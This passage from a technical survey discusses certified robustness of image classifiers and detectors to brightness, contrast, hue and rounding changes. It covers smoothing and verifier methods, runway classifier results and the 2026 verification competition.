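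Li and colleagues' method for rotation is a sounder approach. It samples parameters across the range, obtains a pixel-noise certificate around each resulting picture, and checks that these certificates cover everything in between. The method also works for clipped brightness, because clipping cannot move two pictures further apart. If each certificate has an l2 radius of 0.5, covering brightness shifts of ±40% on ImageNet takes about 310 samples. However, the classifier must tolerate strong pixel noise, and on ImageNet the noise-smoothed rotation classifier is far less accurate on unaltered pictures than the brightness classifier.

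### Rounding to 256 levels

When an editor brightens a stored 8-bit picture, rounding leaves the shift uniform across all unclipped values. A shift of 0.15 equals 38.25 levels, so each of these values rises by exactly 38 levels, or 0.149. Rounding never takes a shift outside a certified range of ±0.4, because 0.4 is exactly 102 levels.

After a contrast change, the rounding error varies with the pixel level. A factor of 0.8 takes level 101 to 81 after rounding, but takes both 102 and 103 to 82. The error is at most half a level per value, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over a whole image, the l2 norm of the error is at most 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on ImageNet, and typically about 0.06 and 0.44.

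Double smoothing can handle errors of this size, but on ImageNet this greatly reduces certified accuracy. In Fischer and colleagues' rotation tests, raising E from 0.95 to 1.35 increased the share of pictures for which the bound held from 75% to 99%, but halved certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees, from 12% to 6%. Their ImageNet bounds come from random samples of rotations, so these certificates hold only against random attacks. Rounding has a known maximum error, so bounding it requires no such sampling.

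Mohapatra and colleagues' layer does not round either. A verifier could allow for rounding by adding an independent error of up to 0.002 to each of the layer's output values. This bound is one sixteenth of the usual l∞ radius on CIFAR-10, so the error should be much easier to handle than ordinary pixel noise.

Rounding can also simplify a proof, because it leaves only a finite number of possible images. There are only 205 possible brightness shifts within ±40%, so running the network on each resulting image, clipped and rounded as an editor would save it, gives an exact answer without a verifier. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend exhaustive testing for whole-pixel translations but treat the colour parameters as continuous.

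Exhaustive testing is feasible for contrast too. As the contrast factor rises from 0.6 to 1.4, the saved picture changes only when some value crosses a rounding boundary. It changes at most about 22,000 times, even if the picture contains all 256 levels. Testing one factor between each pair of neighbouring boundaries would take fewer network runs than the 100,000 that Li and colleagues use for one brightness and contrast certificate.

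Hue takes more work to test because the rounded values of different pixels change at different hue shifts. If the largest and smallest channel values in each pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture differ by 50 levels on average, a full turn of the colour wheel produces up to about 300,000 different pictures. Brightness and contrast together could produce tens of millions, which is too many to test for every original.

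These counts apply to edits of the stored file. A camera that photographs the same scene in different light rounds a new set of light values, so the resulting picture may not be among those tested.

### When only the altered picture is available

Researchers compute certified accuracy on test pictures for which they have the unaltered originals, but a classifier in use receives only the altered picture. Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish two guarantees. A distributional guarantee estimates how often the classifier's label for a new picture will stay the same when the picture is altered. An individual guarantee confirms that the classifier gives a particular received picture the same label as it would give the unseen original.

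If brightness shifts are not clipped, a certificate for the received picture can also cover the original. Suppose the received picture is at most 0.4 brighter or darker than the original, and the classifier is certified for all shifts of up to 0.4 from the received picture. One of those shifts restores the original, so the classifier must give both pictures the same label.

This argument fails when pixels are clipped, even if the verifier includes clipping. In the two-pixel example, the original picture, (0.9, 0.85), belongs to class A, but the received picture, (1, 1), belongs to class B at every brightness. No brightness shift of (1, 1) can recover the original, because the two pixels stay equal.

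An individual guarantee would have to cover every original that could have produced the received picture. After a brightness increase of up to 0.4, a white value could originally have been anything from 0.6 to 1. Fischer and colleagues solve the same kind of problem for rotation by calculating an interval for each original pixel. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, they confirmed for 81% of attacked pictures that the label matched the original's. On ImageNet the intervals were too wide, giving an E of about 40. Large clipped highlights would probably cause a similar problem, because each white value would need a wide interval.

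### Results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are versions of the ordinary test sets altered by corruptions such as fog, frost, blur and noise at several levels of severity. Li and colleagues used 500 pictures for each of 19 corruptions, all at the highest severity. They tested classifiers certified against blur, translation, brightness and contrast together, with brightness and contrast ranges of only ±10% on CIFAR-10 and ±20% on ImageNet. They did not test the classifiers certified for brightness and contrast changes of ±40%. The table gives the accuracy of the tested classifiers and of ordinary networks on the corruptions closest to colour changes.

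| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C: ordinary | CIFAR-10-C: Li and colleagues | ImageNet-C: ordinary | ImageNet-C: Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 82.4% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 35.8% |
| Contrast | 23.8% | 49.8% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Saturation | 79.6% | 63.6% | 41.6% | 25.8% |
| Fog | 63.4% | 62.0% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Average of all 19 | 53.9% | 67.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |

At the benchmark's highest level, the contrast changes almost certainly lie outside the certified ranges. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues' classifier has a certified accuracy of 32.8%, so it should label about a third of pictures correctly under any change in its range. It labeled only 5.0% of the contrast pictures correctly. The gap on CIFAR-10 is smaller, with 49.8% accuracy against a certified 58.2%. Clipping and differences between samples could explain a little of these gaps, but not the ImageNet result. The tests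 don't show whether certificates for ±40% would cover the benchmark's milder levels.

The higher averages come mainly from other corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 34.6% to 75.8%. Li and colleagues found that training on brightness and contrast generalised worst. After inspecting the pictures, they suggested that the changes were so severe that even people would struggle to recognise the contents.

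This explanation is plausible for contrast on ImageNet, where AugMix, the general-purpose augmentation method, also reached only 11.6%. It is less convincing for brightness, because the ordinary networks still labelled 82.4% and 56.8% of the pictures correctly. Part of the difference is that the smoothed classifiers are less accurate even on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the brightness corruption lowered both classifiers' accuracy by about 6 points. On ImageNet, it lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy by 26 points and the ordinary network's by 18, so the special training did not help there.

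The benchmark is in one respect an easier test than a certificate, because it has only one altered version of each picture at each level. The ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy is 56.8% on the brightness pictures, but it falls to 19.6% if an attacker can try 100 random shifts within ±40%.

### Light that varies across the picture

Li et al. and Mohapatra et al. certify brightness changes that add the same amount to every pixel. Such a certificate does not cover uneven changes, however wide its range. For example, light from a window brightens one side of a room more than the other, and many lenses darken the corners of a photograph.

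For example, the earlier classifier with the lead x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 correctly labels a picture of two 0.5 pixels under every uniform brightness change. But if the left pixel darkens by 0.06 and the right one brightens by 0.06, the lead becomes −0.02 and the label changes. Normalising the picture's overall brightness and contrast would not undo this change.

Both routes to a certificate can be extended to gradual lighting changes, at least in theory. Let u and v give a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, each from −1 to 1, and add

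b₀ + b₁u + b₂v

to its value. Here b₀ is the overall brightness shift, and b₁ and b₂ set the slopes across and down the picture. Without clipping, two such changes in a row simply add their parameters. Fischer and colleagues prove the smoothing theorem for any number of parameters that add in this way. If all three have the same standard deviation, the certificate covers every combination for which √(b₀² + b₁² + b₂²) is below the usual brightness limit. With a limit of 0.49, for example, it would cover an overall shift of 0.3 combined with a horizontal slope of 0.3. This leaves the left edge unchanged and brightens the right edge by 0.6, so clipping would be a serious problem.

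Gradual shading is easier to certify because it multiplies the pixel values. If the multiplier is e^p, where p varies smoothly across the picture, applying two shadings in a row adds their values of p. The same theorem then applies to the coefficients that describe p. If p is never positive, the shading only darkens the picture, so no pixel values clip. The base classifier would still need training on unevenly lit pictures.

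A perturbation layer for a verifier could multiply each value by 1 plus a weighted sum of position terms, which is linear in the weights. The number of parameters makes this difficult, because a quadratic pattern has six, and cutting each one's range into ten pieces would take a million passes per picture.

Modelling sharp shadows requires further parameters for the position and shape of their edges. Haze usually thickens with distance, so a certificate for an even blend with grey does not cover a hazy landscape. In the benchmark results above, Li and colleagues' classifiers did slightly worse than the ordinary networks on fog.

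### When the label should change

A certificate proves that the classifier keeps its label, but not that the label still describes the altered picture. Li and colleagues aim only for robustness to changes that preserve a picture's meaning, such as rotating a car by 10 degrees, which leaves it recognizable as a car. Moderate brightness changes usually preserve meaning too, but hue changes may not.

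Suppose a classifier has to distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, and a picture of a red light differs from a picture of a green light only by a hue shift of 120 degrees. If the classifier labels both correctly, their certified ranges cannot overlap, so the range from red towards green and the range from green towards red must add up to less than 120 degrees. One of Mohapatra and colleagues' traffic-sign networks has an average certificate of ±139 degrees. A traffic-light classifier with that certificate for either picture would give both the same label.

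Large clipped changes raise the same issue, because no classifier can have correct certificates for both a 3 and a 7 over a range wide enough to turn both images completely black.

The parameter range should therefore depend on the task, and people can help set it by labelling pictures altered by amounts from across the proposed range, without seeing the originals. If they can't recognise a picture, or give it a different label from the original's, the range is too wide for that picture, even if a verifier can certify the classifier over that range.

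## Have such guarantees been obtained for detectors, runway classifiers and other applied systems?

Researchers have proved brightness and contrast guarantees for a few small networks built for practical tasks, but apparently not for full object detectors or for vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. The most thorough case is a classifier that names objects on an airport runway. Its results include the share of pictures that a deterministic verifier can certify at fixed, wide ranges, which is missing for the standard datasets.

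### Runway objects seen from a taxiing aircraft

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues checked a prototype Airbus classifier that could help pilots notice obstacles on the ground. It sorts 32×32-pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs, close to the size of the steering network Wang and colleagues checked in 2018. It labels 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). Airbus does not plan to use this version in its products.

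The researchers used Marabou, a logic-based solver that keeps dividing the problem until it proves robustness, finds a failure or runs out of time. Like Mohapatra and colleagues, they put an extra layer in front of the network, but their layer does not clip pixel values. For brightness, the layer has one input for each pixel and one for the shift b, which it adds to every pixel. Fixing the pixel inputs selects an image, so one extended network works for the whole test set. Letting the pixel inputs vary slightly adds pixel noise to the same query.

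For contrast, the layer turns a pixel value x into μ + t(x − μ), where t is the contrast factor and μ is the mean pixel value, 0.2585. The pixel values are part of the layer's weights, so each picture needs its own network. This query cannot include pixel noise, because the noise would be multiplied by t and Marabou needs the layer to be linear.

| Range | Brightness: proved | Average time per proof | Contrast: proved | Average time per proof |
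|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 97.8% | 80 s | 96.3% | 19 s |
| ±0.2 | 95.2% | 73 s | 93.0% | 19 s |
| ±0.3 | 92.3% | 70 s | 88.1% | 22 s |
| ±0.4 | 90.1% | 75 s | 82.3% | 106 s |
| ±0.5 | 87.3% | 84 s | 73.3% | 29 s |
| ±0.7 | – | – | 42.8% | 241 s |
| ±0.9 | – | – | 21.0% | 64 s |

A contrast range of ±0.5 means factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The contrast percentages are out of all 1,145 correctly labelled pictures, but the brightness percentages are out of 1,097 because the analysis of the other 48, which also covered noise, did not finish in time. Over the whole test set, certified accuracy is at least 71.4% for brightness shifts of ±0.5 and 62.5% for contrast changes of ±0.5.

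Marabou resolved every brightness query on the 1,097 images. Each image without a certificate has a known brightness shift that changes its label, so none of the missing certificates are due to loose bounds.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is about equally robust to brightness and contrast. This is true for the small ranges but not for ±0.5, where the two results differ by 14 points. Strong contrast reduction removes information even without clipping, since a factor of 0 would turn every picture into the same grey. The pictures still certified at ±0.9 may mostly belong to the class the network assigns to an almost uniform grey.

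Noise was much more harmful than brightness shifts. When each pixel could change independently by 0.05, Marabou proved 235 of the 1,097 images robust and found failures for 325, leaving 537 undecided. Even if all the undecided images were robust, the total would be only 70%, compared with 87% for brightness shifts ten times as large. Proofs also took longer, averaging about half an hour for noise of 0.1.

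The missing clipping step weakens the brightness result considerably. With a mean pixel value of about 0.26, at least 48% of the pixel values must be below 0.5. A shift of −0.5 makes these negative, whereas a real camera or editor would turn them black. The contrast certificate avoids this problem for factors below 1, but at a factor of 1.5, values above about 0.75 or below about 0.09 would clip.

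Shrinking the picture matters less. The classifier receives reduced versions of 224-by-224 pictures. If the reduction takes weighted averages of neighbouring pixels, adding the same amount to every pixel before it has the same effect as adding that amount afterwards. The brightness certificate therefore also covers uniform shifts in the larger picture, provided no values are clipped.

### Reusing answers to avoid queries

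Testing all nine contrast ranges on each of 1,145 pictures would take 10,305 queries. Elboher and colleagues needed only 3,915, because a proof for one range also covers every smaller range, and a failure within one range is also a failure within every larger range. Their search therefore starts at ±0.5 and moves to larger ranges after a proof or smaller ones after a failure.

For brightness and noise together, the possible queries form a grid of six brightness ranges by five noise levels. The search starts with no brightness change and the most noise:

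1. If Marabou finds a failure, adding brightness changes cannot remove it. The search marks every larger brightness range at that noise level as a failure and tries the next lower noise level.
2. If Marabou proves robustness, the proof also holds for less noise. The search marks every lower noise level at that brightness range as proved and tries the next larger brightness range.

Each answer removes a row or column from the remaining grid, so the number of queries grows with the sum of the grid's side lengths instead of their product. This holds less well when queries time out, which requires extra searching. The method still supplied 59% of the answers without running the verifier, and used about 12 queries per image.

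The search reduces the number of queries but not the time each one takes. After a proof for contrast changes of ±0.5, the query for ±0.7 checks the whole range again, although only factors from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 1.7 are new. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's system, VeeP, avoids this repetition by proving only the next piece of the range. The two ideas should be easy to combine when only one colour parameter varies.

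### Why a detector needs a different property

A classifier's certificate only has to show that one score stays the highest. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence, and software discards those with low confidence. When the picture darkens, a box can shift off an aircraft while keeping the class "aircraft", or its confidence can fall so low that the software discards it.

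The usual measure of how well a predicted box matches the true one is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This ratio is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A certificate could require the detector to output a box with the right class, enough confidence and a ratio of at least 0.5 at every brightness shift in the range.

Interval bounds on a box's edges also bound this overlap, but the bound is loose if the calculation is careless. Suppose the true box runs from 10 to 20 both across and down. A verifier proves that the predicted left edge lies between 10 and 11 and the right edge between 20 and 21, while the top and bottom are exact. The shared area is then between 90 and 100, and the predicted box's area is between 90 and 110. Combining these intervals as if they varied independently puts the total area covered by the two boxes between 90 and 120,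 which gives an overlap of at least 90/120 = 0.75.

The worst box runs from 11 to 21 and has an overlap of 90/110, or 0.82. The calculation lost precision because it treated the two areas as unrelated, although both depend on the left edge. In this example the overlap simplifies to (20 − left) / (right − 10). Because each edge now appears only once, interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a simpler property for a reduced version of the detector YOLOv2. The network takes a 52-by-52-pixel colour image and produces 845 candidate boxes. For every allowed pixel perturbation, at least one box must predict the same object with confidence above a threshold. The description sets no minimum overlap with the original box. The benchmark has 72 problems and allows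 verifiers an average of five minutes per problem.

Proving that at least one box detects the object is harder than it sounds, because different boxes may detect it at different parameters. For example, one box might detect an aircraft at brightness shifts from −0.4 to 0.1, and a neighbouring box at shifts from 0 to 0.4. The detector finds the aircraft throughout the range, but a verifier that tests one box at a time over the whole range rejects both. The verifier can avoid this by splitting the range at 0.05 and using a different box for each half.

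A brightness layer in front of such a detector would give a query with a single varying input. Nobody seems to have published a certificate of this kind. The nearest case is veriFIRE, which varies the intensity of a fire pattern in the input to a wildfire detector.

### Runway tools for rotation and camera movement

Some newer tools come from aviation but deal with geometric changes instead of colour changes. Cohen and colleagues developed Super-DeepG, a faster version of DeepG, with runway detection during landing in mind. It omits the brightness and contrast changes that DeepG allowed. They tested it on classifiers and plan to extend it to object detection next.

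Brightness would be easy to restore, because adding a brightness shift b to the tool's lower and upper bounds on each rotated pixel gives valid bounds for the rotated and brightened pixel. This loses no precision as long as no pixel values are clipped.

Contrast is harder because its factor multiplies the rotated pixel value. Super-DeepG can bound functions of several parameters, but only by checking a grid of cells. With 250 cells per parameter, which worked well for rotated MNIST digits, adding contrast would increase the number of cells per pixel from 250 to 62,500. Bounding the multiplication separately would avoid the larger grid, but the bound would probably be looser.

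In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) verify networks against changes in the camera's position and angle when the scene is mostly flat, such as a runway or a traffic sign. One of their test cases is a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible. The method changes where each pixel value comes from but does not brighten or recolour it. Durand and colleagues group hue and brightness with the changes that an lp ball can capture, which is reasonable only for slight shifts.

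### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition is the main public comparison of verifiers, and in 2026 it had 13 entrants and 30 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the benchmarks, and none of them tests uniform changes in brightness, contrast, hue or saturation. Most of the image benchmarks use pixel noise. Two others test sheared digits and tiny camera movements, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres. The seven undescribed benchmarks could still include colour changes, but most of their names suggest other subjects, such as cruise control, collision avoidance and malware.

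The closest match is the Relusplitter benchmark, which rewrites networks from earlier competitions to be harder to verify while giving the same outputs. One of its four sources is "Cifar Biasfield". A bias field is a smooth variation in brightness across an image, so these problems concern uneven lighting rather than a uniform change in brightness.

Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems and Vibecheck, a new entrant, solved 3,108, but these overall scores do not show which verifiers solved the bias-field problems. Strong results on pixel noise and control problems make both good candidates for colour queries, though they would still need to be tested on them.

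Such a test would now be easier to write because the competition's new property format can express linear relations between inputs. A property can directly require every pixel to equal its original value plus the same offset b. The old format could not express such relations, so a brightness change required an extra layer in the network.

In the competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such cases and α,β-CROWN had one. Such an error could leave an aircraft system with a false certificate, so Elboher and colleagues plan to use a version of Marabou that produces a proof of each result, which a separate program can check.

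### Transformers, segmentation and vision-language models

Vision transformers split a picture into patches and compare each patch with the others. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the standard ViT-Base. Their designers also replaced one of the usual normalisation steps to make verification easier. The property allows each pixel value to change by up to 1/255, so a successful proof covers brightness shifts of only about ±0.004.

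Zhang and colleagues obtained guarantees for ViT-Base against changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, but these guarantees allow up to 5% of random changes to fail. After suitable training, randomised smoothing could give a full brightness certificate. However, Li and colleagues use 100,000 votes, which would take almost three hours at a tenth of a second each without parallel processing.

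A segmentation network gives every pixel its own label, for instance to separate road from pavement or a tumour from healthy tissue. A 224-by-224 picture then has 50,176 labels, and researchers must state whether a certificate covers all of them or only a share. Smoothing must also divide its permitted error among the pixels, so keeping the total at 0.1% allows each pixel an error of only about 2 in 100 million. With 100,000 unanimous votes, this reduces the limit on certified brightness shifts only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the random shifts. Pixels near the edges of objects are more likely to be difficult to certify, because their votes are often divided.

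Some verifiers, including the competition entrant NNV, already accept segmentation networks. But there seem to be no published certificates for hue or saturation changes in segmentation or medical imaging, and few if any for uniform brightness and contrast changes. This gap matters in medicine, where brightness and contrast can differ between scanners.

Vision-language models also seem to have no published colour certificates. A model that chooses the best caption from a fixed list acts as a classifier, so the smoothing theorem applies unchanged. Free-text answers need a new definition of success. "A red car" and "the car is red" should probably count as the same answer, but a program has to decide this reliably before counting the votes.
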